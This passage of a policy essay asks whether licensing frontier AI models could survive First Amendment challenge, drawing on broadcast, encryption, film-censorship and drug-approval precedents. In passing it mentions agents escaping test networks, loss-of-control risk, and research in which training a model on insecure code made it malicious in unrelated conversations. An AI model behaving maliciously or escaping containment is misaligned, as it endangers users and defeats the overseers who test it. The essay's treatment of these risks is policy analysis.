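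In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court dealt with free speech in a single paragraph. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that radio, unlike other modes of expression, "inherently is not available to all". If refusing a licence violated the applicant's freedom of speech, everyone the FCC turned away would have a constitutional claim, and it could not turn anyone away. But Frankfurter added that Congress had not authorised the FCC to choose applicants by their political, economic or social views, and that if it had, the issue would be "wholly different".

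The Court extended this reasoning in 1969. A radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, had broadcast an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, who had written a book criticising Senator Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time under the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover public issues and present opposing views.

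The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's order 8–0 in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC*. Justice Byron White gave the example of 100 people who want licences when there are only ten frequencies. All 100 have the same claim, but the government must refuse 90 of them or nobody will hear anything. The ten who get licences have no constitutional right to them. White concluded that the government can therefore make each licensee act as a "proxy or fiduciary" for the community and broadcast views other than the owner's.

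In this argument, scarcity justifies refusing licenses to the 90 applicants, and that refusal justifies imposing obligations on the ten licensees toward everyone else. Newspapers have no such obligations because the government did not keep anyone else from publishing.

The broadcasters replied that the shortage was over, and FCC figures for 1968 partly supported them. In the ten largest markets, stations or applicants had claimed all 40 commercial channels in the older VHF television band and 44 of the 45 in the newer UHF band. Across the hundred largest markets, though, 84 of the 297 UHF channels were free. The Court answered that spectrum as a whole was still crowded, and that established stations owed much of their advantage to the government, which had chosen them before the newer channels opened.

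### Newspapers, cable and the internet

Five years later the Court considered almost the same rule for newspapers. A 1913 Florida law required a newspaper that attacked a candidate for office to print the candidate's reply for free. Pat Tornillo, who was running for the state legislature, invoked it against the Miami Herald. He also argued from scarcity, saying that chains had bought up newspapers, that only 4 per cent of large cities still had effective newspaper competition, and that starting a new paper had become almost impossible.

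The Supreme Court discussed these arguments at length and allowed that they might have some validity, but in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* it struck down the law because the law intruded on "the function of editors". The opinion did not mention *Red Lion*. White, who had written the *Red Lion* opinion, agreed with the result and wrote that society must accept the risk that the press will not present every view. The two cases are hard to reconcile if the concern is how few people control the news, but easier if the concern is why there are so few. Without the government, 100 would-be broadcasters would drown one another out, whereas 100 would-be publishers could all publish, though most would lose money.

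Congress had required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to judge this rule by the lenient broadcasting standard, because cable had neither scarce spectrum nor interfering signals. According to MTSU, five justices still upheld the rule in 1997 under the test for laws that burden speech without being aimed at its content. A regulator's rule can therefore survive a First Amendment challenge even when the Red Lion standard does not apply.

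In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a law against sending indecent material to minors online. The Court listed three reasons for treating broadcasting differently: a long history of government regulation, the scarcity of frequencies when broadcasting began, and its "invasive" nature, meaning that listeners can come across a programme by accident. It found that none applied to the internet, where anyone with a telephone line could reach a worldwide audience.

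None of them fits AI models well either. The United States has never licensed AI developers, a person has to open a chatbot to get an answer from it, and one company's model takes up no space that another needs. Money and chips are scarce in frontier AI, since few companies can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. But Tornillo argued from this kind of scarcity, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

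A government could also create a shortage by capping the number of licences, then argue that licence holders owed duties to everyone else. In a footnote to Red Lion, the Court declined to say whether a shortage that the FCC itself created, by limiting stations to the number the market would support, could justify the fairness doctrine. A cap on AI developers would therefore depend on an argument that the Court has left undecided for more than 50 years. The argument would also be circular, because the government would be justifying its power to refuse licences by pointing to a shortage that its own refusals had created.

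The scarcity rationale has become weak even for television. *The FCC's Public Interest Notice Is a House of Cards* (Inserra, 2026) gives the example of Stephen Colbert, who could not show an interview with James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate, on CBS because of concerns about the FCC's equal-time rule for candidates. Colbert put it on YouTube, where it had more than 5.3 million views in under 48 hours, about twice his show's usual television audience. Inserra works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has long opposed such rules. The Supreme Court has not overruled *Red Lion*, but AI law would gain little by relying on it.

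Courts have upheld broadcast licences because radio frequencies are scarce. That reasoning doesn't extend to AI models, which aren't scarce in the same way, but AI licensing may not need it. Aircraft makers need a certificate for each design although there is no shortage of designs, and few people would say this violates their freedom of speech. The main question is whether an AI model is more like an aircraft or a newspaper.

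### Is a file of weights speech?

The nearest precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s US export rules classed strong encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle in a paper and as source code, the form in which programmers write and read software. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech.

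A panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999 and struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadlines and gave applicants no adequate way to go to court. The full court then decided to rehear the case, which set the panel's opinion aside, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but is not binding precedent.

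*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that judges should also consider what the code does. The next year another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a hackers' magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that code can be both speech and a tool, and that the order targeted the program's function as a tool.

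In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI licensing. They think courts would probably protect as speech the programs that train and run a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They doubt courts would protect the weights, since nobody uses trillions of numbers to explain an idea. They compare weights with object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, and read *Bernstein* as denying it protection. But the panel ruled only on source code and did not decide whether object code is protected.

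Illegibility alone is a poor test of whether the First Amendment protects model weights, because it protects digital photographs and music files, and nobody reads the numbers in those either. A more convincing difference is that a photograph shows the same picture to everyone who opens the file, while a model's output depends on what the user asks for. The developer would reply that it decides what the model will say and refuse to say, and that these decisions are editorial judgements like those of the Miami Herald. The Supreme Court strengthened that reply in 2024, when it described social media companies' choices about which posts to show as expressive.

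Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the text a model writes as the speech of the person using the model, much as they protect what somebody types on a word processor, but not to treat the model as a speaker with rights of its own. The public also has a right to receive speech, which the Supreme Court applied even to foreign propaganda in 1965. In May 2025, however, a federal trial judge in Florida was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. She made this preliminary ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot. No higher court has settled the point.

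Supporters of a licence can avoid much of the free-speech objection by arguing that a safety rule is aimed at what the model does. Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architects express ideas in its design but must still include fire exits if the city requires them. They cite decisions that allowed the government to prosecute an engineer who exported software for simulating nuclear reactions, to make sellers of stock-trading software register, and to restrict computer files for making untraceable guns. The gun files are the closest match to open weights, because anyone who downloads them can use them to make something dangerous.

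How hard a law is to defend depends mainly on what it does to speech, as the table shows.

| What the law does | What the government must show | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the publication of particular information | Publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage | A ban on publishing a paper about training methods |
| Restricts speech because of its subject | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest ("strict scrutiny") | A requirement that models withhold instructions for biological weapons |
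| Restricts speech as a side effect of another aim | The rule serves an important interest and does not go much further than it needs to ("intermediate scrutiny") | A requirement that agents cannot escape from a test network |

A licence that dealt only with theft of the weights, hacking and control of agents would usually fall into the last row. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law of this sort, which required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted that Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on 170 million Americans and that this aim was unrelated to what people said on the app.

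Licensing is harder to justify for biological weapons, because officials would have to read the model's answers and object to some of them because of their subject, which normally triggers strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. The government did not have to show that either group was planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher therefore think a court could accept a risk that has not yet materialised, at least for biological weapons, but warn that loss of control, the danger that worries some researchers most, may prove too abstract for some courts.

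A safety requirement might also change what models say about other matters. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious in conversations unrelated to code. A developer could argue that compulsory safety training would similarly alter its model's opinions. Mark and Scher reply that such side effects are not the purpose of the training, and contrast it with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which changes the subject when users ask about the Tiananmen Square protests. Their reply is sound as long as officials test for risks of weapons and escape, and not for political views.

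### Permission to publish

Licensing is awkward for speech because it applies before anything is published. The government can punish a newspaper for printing something unlawful, but courts are very suspicious of a prior restraint, a ban on expression before it takes place. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The first row of the table gives Justice Potter Stewart's test from that case.

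The government has met that test at least once. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information, so no higher court reviewed the decision. The order failed because somebody else published, and a refusal to release a model can fail the same way.

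Mark and Scher think that a law classifying AI research as secret would often fail Stewart's test, because the government does not yet have hard evidence of what superintelligence could do, as it did for the hydrogen bomb. They expect courts to be more lenient towards a licence for releasing models, treating it as an administrative restraint, which the government can defend if it provides certain procedural safeguards. Their optimism about licensing deserves some caution, because both want the government to restrict dangerous AI and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has campaigned for a halt to the most advanced AI development.

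The safeguards come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who managed a cinema in Baltimore, showed one without submitting it, although the state conceded that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It still allowed states to license films, but set rules for how a licensing system must work.

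1. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
2. Any ban before a judge has ruled must be brief.
3. The court must decide quickly.
4. The censor has to prove that the law does not protect the film.

Later cases also required clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse whomever they dislike.

These rules would greatly change an AI licence. Under the certification scheme that Cole Salvador proposed, a model stays unreleased if officials do nothing, whereas *Freedman* would require the agency to allow its release. The burden of proof would also move from the applicant to the government. Screening protects the public against unknown risks because the applicant must prove safety. A government that had to prove danger would probably lose when nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is. The draft bill that Anthropic showed members of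 Congress already follows the *Freedman* pattern, since officials must persuade a federal judge, and it has the same weakness.

Some licences that affect speech do not need these safeguards. Chicago required a permit for gatherings of more than 50 people in its parks, and in 2002 the Supreme Court held that the city did not have to go to court each time it refused one. The rule applied equally to picnics and protests, and officials did not read speeches in advance. They still had to decide within 28 days, give reasons and follow standards that a judge could check.

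An AI licence could resemble either a park permit or film censorship, depending on what officials examine. An agency that checks whether the weights are secure and whether agents stay where their developer put them acts much like the park authority. If it reads a model's answers and decides which ones the public may see, it starts to resemble the board of censors. The agency could make the two kinds of decision in separate proceedings, so that a court ruling against one would not invalidate the other.

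The strength of a speech claim also depends on the stage at which officials intervene. The claim is weakest against a licence to train a model or run a data centre, which restricts an industrial activity before there is anything to publish. It still has some force there, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell only on the press. The claim is strongest against a ban on publishing weights, which is also the hardest restriction to enforce once a copy gets out.

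Delay is a problem even if the speech claim fails. New rules usually require a draft, a public comment period and, for important rules, a White House review. Mark and Scher warn that this process is slower than progress in AI, although rules about military or foreign affairs can skip the comment period. A slow decision on a single application can amount to a refusal, because the developer's model will be out of date after a year's wait for a licence.

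An agency would also need clear authority from Congress, because the major questions doctrine requires it for decisions of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used that doctrine against a climate regulation in 2022, and in 2024 it stopped deferring to agencies' own readings of their statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could require licences for frontier models. They doubt that the president could do so under the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used for his reporting rules, because that law is mainly about securing supplies. A president who tried would be in the position Herbert Hoover was in as commerce secretary in 1926, when a judge found that his orders to radio stations had no legal basis.

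### Who owns the airwaves, and who owns knowledge

A second justification for broadcast rules is the idea that the public owns the airwaves and may set terms for their use. Morrison lists public ownership among the assumptions behind the 1927 Act and notes that the radio industry generally accepted that broadcasting was a privilege. The law itself is narrower, allowing private parties to use the channels but not own them.

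Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Act, said that its purpose from the beginning was "to prevent private ownership of wave lengths". Hazlett (2024), in *Abolish the FCC*, quotes him as evidence that Congress was not responding to chaos. Hazlett argues that radio had developed in an orderly way from 1921 to 1926, and that Congress wanted to keep control political and get around the First Amendment. Dill's words do show that public control was a choice, since Congress could have recognised property in frequencies instead. The claim about the First Amendment is harder to believe, because the same Act forbade the commission to censor programmes.

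In *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission* (2026), Bob Topper, a retired engineer, observes that the law treats the radio spectrum as an asset of the people, though nobody can physically own it. He proposes that Congress treat public-domain knowledge the same way. A new commission would act as trustee of that knowledge and regulate AI so that its conclusions are truthful, "based on reason and factual evidence", and comply with the law. He regards the internet as a warning, because Congress did not regulate it and misinformation spread.

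The proposal has an obvious appeal, since developers have built very valuable products out of what other people wrote, but a trustee looks after something that careless use would spoil, and training a model on a book doesn't spoil it. If two stations use one channel, listeners lose both programmes, whereas a thousand companies can train models on Darwin's works and leave them as good as before. Public ownership also can't replace scarcity as a reason for licensing, because Congress inferred it from scarcity. A Senate committee wrote in 1959, in a passage the Supreme Court quoted in Red Lion, that broadcast frequencies were limited and had "therefore" come to be a public trust.

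Anyone can already use public-domain knowledge freely. Making it a public asset with a trustee would take that freedom from everyone, including people who have never trained a model. It also wouldn't cover the copyrighted works that make up much of developers' training data. A company could leave out the public-domain material or argue that it had bought what it needed elsewhere.

Public ownership also does not release the government from the First Amendment. Streets and parks belong to the public, and speech there receives some of the strongest protection. The truth requirement would cause the most trouble. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled for a man convicted of lying about winning the Medal of Honor, and the leading opinion refused to treat false statements as generally unprotected. Topper dismisses First Amendment objections as foolish, but his commission of political appointees would have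 to rule on whether a model's account of an election or a vaccine was true.

A more modest version of the scarcity argument might work, because the government owns some scarce resources that AI developers want, such as federal land for data centres and time on the supercomputers at national laboratories. It can attach safety conditions when it leases or lends them. Those conditions would bind only developers who accepted them, so the most careless developers could avoid them by declining.

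### What officials can do with a licence

The law that replaced the 1927 Act kept its ban on censorship, but officials have still used licences against broadcasters they disliked. According to Inserra, the FCC and other agencies under President Kennedy helped drive hundreds of conservative radio broadcasters off the air, and President Nixon's White House threatened the three television networks with FCC action. In 2004 Democratic members of Congress pressed the FCC to investigate Sinclair, which planned to show a film attacking Senator John Kerry. The FCC's Republican chairman refused to block the film but said the agency could investigate afterwards, and Sinclair did not show all of it.

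In Inserra's view, the FCC has used the same powers more aggressively since Brendan Carr became chairman in 2025. Carr revived a complaint that CBS had distorted an interview with Kamala Harris. Paramount, which owned CBS and needed the FCC's approval for its merger with Skydance, paid $16 million to settle President Trump's lawsuit over the interview. Skydance then promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS News.

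In September 2025, after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks on his ABC show that FCC chairman Brendan Carr suggested were inconsistent with the network's public interest obligations. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said. ABC suspended the show the same day and brought it back within a week. Carr denied having threatened any licences and blamed the suspension on Kimmel's ratings, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, compared his words to those of a mafia boss.

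The pressure continued in 2026, when Carr warned during the conflict with Iran that stations running "hoaxes and news distortions" could lose their licences. The FCC then ordered the stations owned by Disney, ABC's parent company, to apply early for licence renewal. Inserra calls the order unprecedented, and ABC called it unlawful, arbitrary and unconstitutional.

The FCC defended its position in a public notice that year, describing spectrum as "a finite public resource bound by the limits of physics" and licensees as public trustees. Citing earlier cases, it added that some regulation of broadcasters enhances freedom of speech. Inserra concedes that the courts have allowed the FCC this power, although he thinks they were wrong. But the notice's legal argument goes further than Red Lion. In that case the Court upheld a right of reply and said that censoring a particular programme, or letting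 the government's own view dominate the airwaves, would raise more serious questions. The right of reply gave Fred Cook time to answer an attack, whereas the pressure on broadcasters over Kimmel took Kimmel off the air for several days.

Officials can influence a company without taking away its licence. Suppose a company's stations are worth $5 billion and it thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of losing them in a quarrel with the FCC. It should be willing to pay up to $100 million to avoid the quarrel, and dropping a comedian may cost much less. The agency does not have to prove anything or even open a case. A frontier developer might be easier to influence than Disney, because most of the developer's income could depend on a single licence, while Disney also has theme parks and film studios.

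A safety licence need not give officials as much discretion as the FCC's "public interest" standard does. That standard is vague because officials had to compare programmes, and the Court rejected NBC's argument that it should cover only engineering. An AI law could list the dangers that justify a refusal and forbid officials to consider a model's opinions. The ban alone would not be enough, since radio law has had a similar one from the start and officials compared programmes anyway. Models' opinions already attract political interest. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth and ideological neutrality. That order covers only government purchases, but a licensing agency with a vague standard could apply the same preferences to every model on the market.

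Even a narrow standard leaves officials some discretion. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. An official with worse motives could do the same to a developer whose chatbot had annoyed the president, and each request for more safety data would look reasonable by itself. Deadlines and quick access to a judge would limit such abuse, but they would also have made it harder for Kelsey to keep delaying approval.

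## Who gains from a licence

Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, although a developer whose income depended on one licence would have good reason to fear the officials who could withdraw it. Commercial broadcasters also wanted federal licensing in the 1920s. Companies seldom ask for rules that hurt them more than they help, so critics suspect that such requests are meant to keep competitors out. The Radio Act of 1927 is a good test of this suspicion because scholars have argued for decades over who wanted it and why.

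### A bargain with Congress

Thomas Hazlett has argued since 1990 that Congress knew it could leave frequencies to the courts and chose licences because they suited politicians and large stations better. In 1926 an Illinois court ruled for the Chicago Tribune, showing how judges could protect whoever had used a frequency first. Under the same rule, newcomers could have claimed unoccupied frequencies. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, describes the Act as a trade in which established stations accepted a duty to serve the public interest in return for protection from new competitors, and members of Congress gained influence over programmes that the First Amendment would otherwise have denied them.

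Some of Hazlett's evidence comes from the people involved. Senator Dill, the Act's author, recalled that commercial broadcasters were the first to suggest a "public interest" test. Herbert Hoover wrote in his memoirs, which the Hoover Institution quotes from Hazlett's work, that "the very success of the voluntary system" had made legislation harder to get. Hazlett concludes that Hoover stopped regulating in July 1926 so that disorder would force Congress to act. The memoirs show that Hoover thought good order was delaying his bill, but he also had a legal reason to stop, because the Department of Justice had told him the day before that he lacked the power to continue.

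Hazlett, in *Herbert Hoover's Radio Malware Turns 90*, writes that the new commission quickly forced about 200 stations off the air, most of them non-profits owned by unions, universities and towns. White counted only 89. Hazlett also says that the commission crushed stations with a point of view, and names WCFL in Chicago, but the city's unions kept that station until 1978. His other examples are stronger. In 1945 the commission abandoned the band it had given to FM, a rival to the established AM stations, because of a theory about sunspots that he calls risible. And the economist Harvey Levin estimated in 1980 that about 80 per cent of the profits of VHF television stations came simply from holding a licence. Economists call such income a rent, because it comes from owning something scarce.

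### The fear of a single voice

Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, agree with Hazlett that lawmakers did not choose licences out of ignorance. But in the hearings and floor debates of the 1920s they found a different motive, the fear that a few owners would control what Americans heard. Representative Ewin Davis called radio "the most potent political instrument of the future". Representative Luther Johnson of Texas said in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper in the country, other people could start new ones, but if it bought most of the powerful radio stations, nobody could replace them because the number of stations was limited.

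The Commerce Department routinely transferred a licence to whoever bought the station. Senator James Couzens of Michigan was worried about this, and asked the department's solicitor whether one company could take over broadcasting in Chicago by buying its stations one after another. The solicitor said there was no sign of this yet. Couzens replied that Congress should make such a takeover impossible, and that owners should not be able to charge buyers for the government's permission.

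On this account, licensing was justified because channels were scarce and whoever held them could also influence elections. Newspapers could influence elections but were not scarce, so lawmakers did not license them. Moss and Fein compare a market in frequencies with a market in votes, which would give votes to the people who wanted them most and leave no shortage, but would ruin elections. Preventing interference was therefore only part of what Congress wanted, and property rights could have achieved that part.

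Several details support them. The Act barred foreigners, and companies in which they could vote more than a fifth of the stock, from holding licences. Station owners gained nothing from this rule, which reduced the number of people who could buy their stations. Small broadcasters wanted regulation too. In 1924 a representative of the independent stations warned Congress that a monopoly might decide from a private office that "only one kind of politics" could go on the air. Johnson opposed the House bill because he thought it too weak against monopoly.

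The American Civil Liberties Union, which had no stations to protect, also wanted officials to choose who got licences. Hazlett's *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* quotes the ACLU's suggestion that if three unions already had stations in a district, the next licence might go to a bank rather than a fourth union. Hazlett treats this as a wish to replace listeners' choices with those of officials, but it is hard to see what the ACLU stood to gain beyond the variety of opinion it asked for.

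### Decisions that separate the two accounts

Speeches cannot show whether lawmakers feared monopoly or wanted power over broadcasters, because a politician who wanted that power would also have warned about monopoly. Moss and Fein admit that nobody may ever be certain of the lawmakers' motives. Decisions are more useful evidence when the two motives would have led to different choices.

The big radio companies opposed widening the broadcast band, and in 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen it. More channels would have made it harder for a few voices to dominate radio, but established stations had reason to oppose them. Moss and Fein concede in a note that the decision fits Hazlett's account better than theirs. They also concede that fear of monopoly does not explain why Congress regulated every user of radio and not only broadcasters.

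Even here the evidence is mixed. The historian Richard John pointed out in 2025 that manufacturers of radio sets also had a stake, because listeners could not have tuned their existing receivers to stations on new wavelengths. Keeping the band narrow therefore protected people who already owned radios as well as the stations they listened to. Moss and Decker (2014), in *Capturing History*, discuss the same decision and warn against assuming that an industry controls its regulator just because it benefits from a ruling.

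The refusal to charge for licences is better evidence for Hazlett. In 1929 the commission itself proposed fees that would rise with a station's power and hours, and in 1932 a fee bill passed the House, but neither became law. A fee would not have let a rich company buy up the frequencies, because officials would still have chosen the licence holders. Fear of monopoly therefore does not explain why Congress kept giving licences away. Hazlett's explanation is that a broadcaster with a valuable free licence and no firm right to keep it will heed a regulator's disapproval.

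The ban on foreign owners favours Moss and Fein, for the reason already given. Both sides cite Congress's decision to exclude broadcasting when it finally allowed auctions in 1993. Politicians who thought broadcasting too important to sell would have excluded it, but so would politicians who wanted to keep their influence over it. Letters in which stations and members of Congress discussed terms would be better evidence, as would a comparison of members' votes with the number of large stations in their districts.

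The two accounts are partly compatible, because Moss and Fein mainly explain why Congress acted, and Hazlett is most convincing about what followed. Couzens said he did not want to create "a franchise value" for the privilege of broadcasting, but within a few decades a television licence was worth far more than the station's equipment. Lawmakers could have had an honest and sensible reason for licensing and still have made the licence holders rich. A company may also support a good rule for selfish reasons. Asking what an AI licence would do to competitors is therefore a more useful way to judge it than asking why a company supports it.

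### What AI companies have asked for

OpenAI has asked for binding rules at least twice. Altman's 2023 proposal covered only work above a certain scale of capabilities. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, a broader category than licences. It has been less keen on some particular rules. In June 2023, a month after Altman testified, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as "high risk" under the AI Act.

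Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework in June 2026 and later turned it into a draft federal bill. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the framework applies only to developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic is well above these figures, so its own proposal would require it and other covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and submit to regular outside evaluation.

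The bill would also benefit the companies it covers. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would bar every federal agency except the Department of Commerce from suspending a model. A company that operates in all 50 states would save a good deal by following one set of rules. According to Baker Botts, no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths, the scale of harm that the bill's power to block a model is meant to prevent. Most of the daily duties resemble things Anthropic already does, so they would cost Anthropic less than they would cost a rival that does none of them. The duties may still be a good idea, but Anthropic's support for the bill is weak evidence that they are strict enough.

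Meta has often argued the other side. In an open letter of July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that open models would be safer than closed ones because many people could examine them, and that they would stop a few companies from controlling the technology. The second argument resembles the one Johnson made for licensing in 1926, but Zuckerberg used it to support letting anyone have the model. He could do so because models, unlike radio channels, can be copied.

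Zuckerberg also gave a commercial reason in the same letter. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away did not reduce its income as it would have reduced OpenAI's. Tom Wheeler observed in his Brookings essay that Meta had built its corporate strategy around open release. Requiring a licence to publish weights would therefore have restricted Meta but barely affected companies with closed models. On both sides of the dispute, companies' views about safety closely match their business plans, so a company's support for a view is little evidence of whether it is right.

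### A threshold and a dial with 96 channels

Anthropic's thresholds and the radio band both separate companies inside the system from those outside it, but with opposite effects on competition. In 1927 licensed stations used valuable channels for free, and the fixed number of channels shielded them from applicants, who could not broadcast at all. A size threshold instead burdens incumbents, which pay for evaluators and reports, while new competitors below it may train and sell models without extra duties.

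Even if smaller companies are exempt, licensing can give the largest companies some protection from competition, because compliance weighs more heavily on companies just above the threshold. Suppose that compliance costs every covered company $50 million a year. A company with $20 billion of AI revenue would spend 0.25 per cent of it on compliance, and one with $600 million would spend more than 8 per cent. A third company, with $400 million of revenue and modest research spending, would be exempt. It would then have a reason to stay small, or to sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department, which would leave the largest companies with fewer rivals. Duties that grew gradually with revenue would avoid most of this problem.

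The greater weakness of a size threshold is that it does not measure danger. The 10^26 FLOP training run in the earlier example cost about $440 million. A company with revenue below $500 million could pay for that run, spend the same amount on other research, and still have no duties, because its research spending would be under $1 billion. If efficiency improved threefold a year, training an equally capable model would cost only about $50 million two years later. A single careless developer can undo the care of all the others, as the owner of the lowest stretch of dike can, and that developer might well be small.

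Legislators therefore have to choose between an exemption that is fair to new companies and a rule that covers every dangerous model. The subsidies that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 are one way to avoid this choice, because small developers would have to meet the standard but would not pay the whole cost. American drug law does something similar. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug that needs clinical data, and it waives the fee for a small company's first application but still requires the trials.

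### Golden tickets

Wheeler's warning about licences comes from experience, since the FCC issues and enforces more than three million of them. He wrote that spectrum licensing excluded competitors and enriched incumbents by creating near-monopolies. Congress and the FCC had hoped that broadcast licences would also promote competition, fairness and a variety of voices, but over time the industry persuaded officials to weaken or drop the duties meant to achieve this. Licence holders used the political influence that came with their wealth to protect their licences. Wheeler thought a licence for the largest AI companies would be another "golden ticket".

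In the 1980s, the FCC gave away about 1,400 mobile-phone licences by lottery, and the response showed how much a scarce licence is worth. According to Hazlett, the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications, many from companies that existed only to enter the draw, and the entrants probably wasted between $500 million and $1 billion on applying.

A screening licence with no limit on numbers need not work this way. Nobody can sell a pilot's licence, and it would not fetch much anyway, because any buyer able to fly safely could earn one. If a new AI developer could get a licence by spending $30 million and waiting six months, it would not pay an existing holder more than $30 million plus whatever it would gain by starting six months earlier. The cost and delay of getting a new licence limit how much an existing one can be worth. A television licence had no such limit, because the FCC would not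 issue another for the same channel.

The cost and delay of getting a licence may themselves be enough to keep competitors out. Adding $50 million of compliance to a $440 million training run raises the cost by about 11 per cent, which is unlikely to deter anyone who can afford the run. The same compliance would double the cost of a $50 million run by a company trying to catch up. Delay may be worse, because a model that waits six months for approval may no longer be competitive. Wheeler's own remedy, behavioural standards for everyone who offers AI, has the same problem, because a small company would find them harder to afford than a large one.

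Drug approval is a screening system with no cap on the number of approvals. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the stricter FDA rules that began in 1962 greatly reduced the research productivity of small American drug companies. Large companies bore costs too, but they gained enough sales from the loss of smaller competitors to make up for those costs. This is good evidence that screening can enrich incumbents even without a limit on the number of licences. It does not show that the rules were a mistake, because Thomas measured their effect on competition, not the harm they prevented by keeping unsafe drugs from patients.

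Medical devices are a partial exception. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited about 7 months (34 per cent) longer than later applicants. The pioneer had to discover what the FDA required, and its competitors benefited. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers, probably because they could not afford the wait. Approval times depended little on how novel the technology was, but they fell considerably once the FDA published objective guidelines.

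An AI agency would start without such guidelines, since nobody yet knows which tests show that a frontier model is safe. The first applicants would probably face the slowest and most expensive reviews. Large developers could afford them, and could also influence the agency's requirements, because the agency would be learning from their models. Later and smaller applicants could meet those requirements at much lower cost if the agency published them, but small companies would have to work them out for themselves if it settled each case privately.
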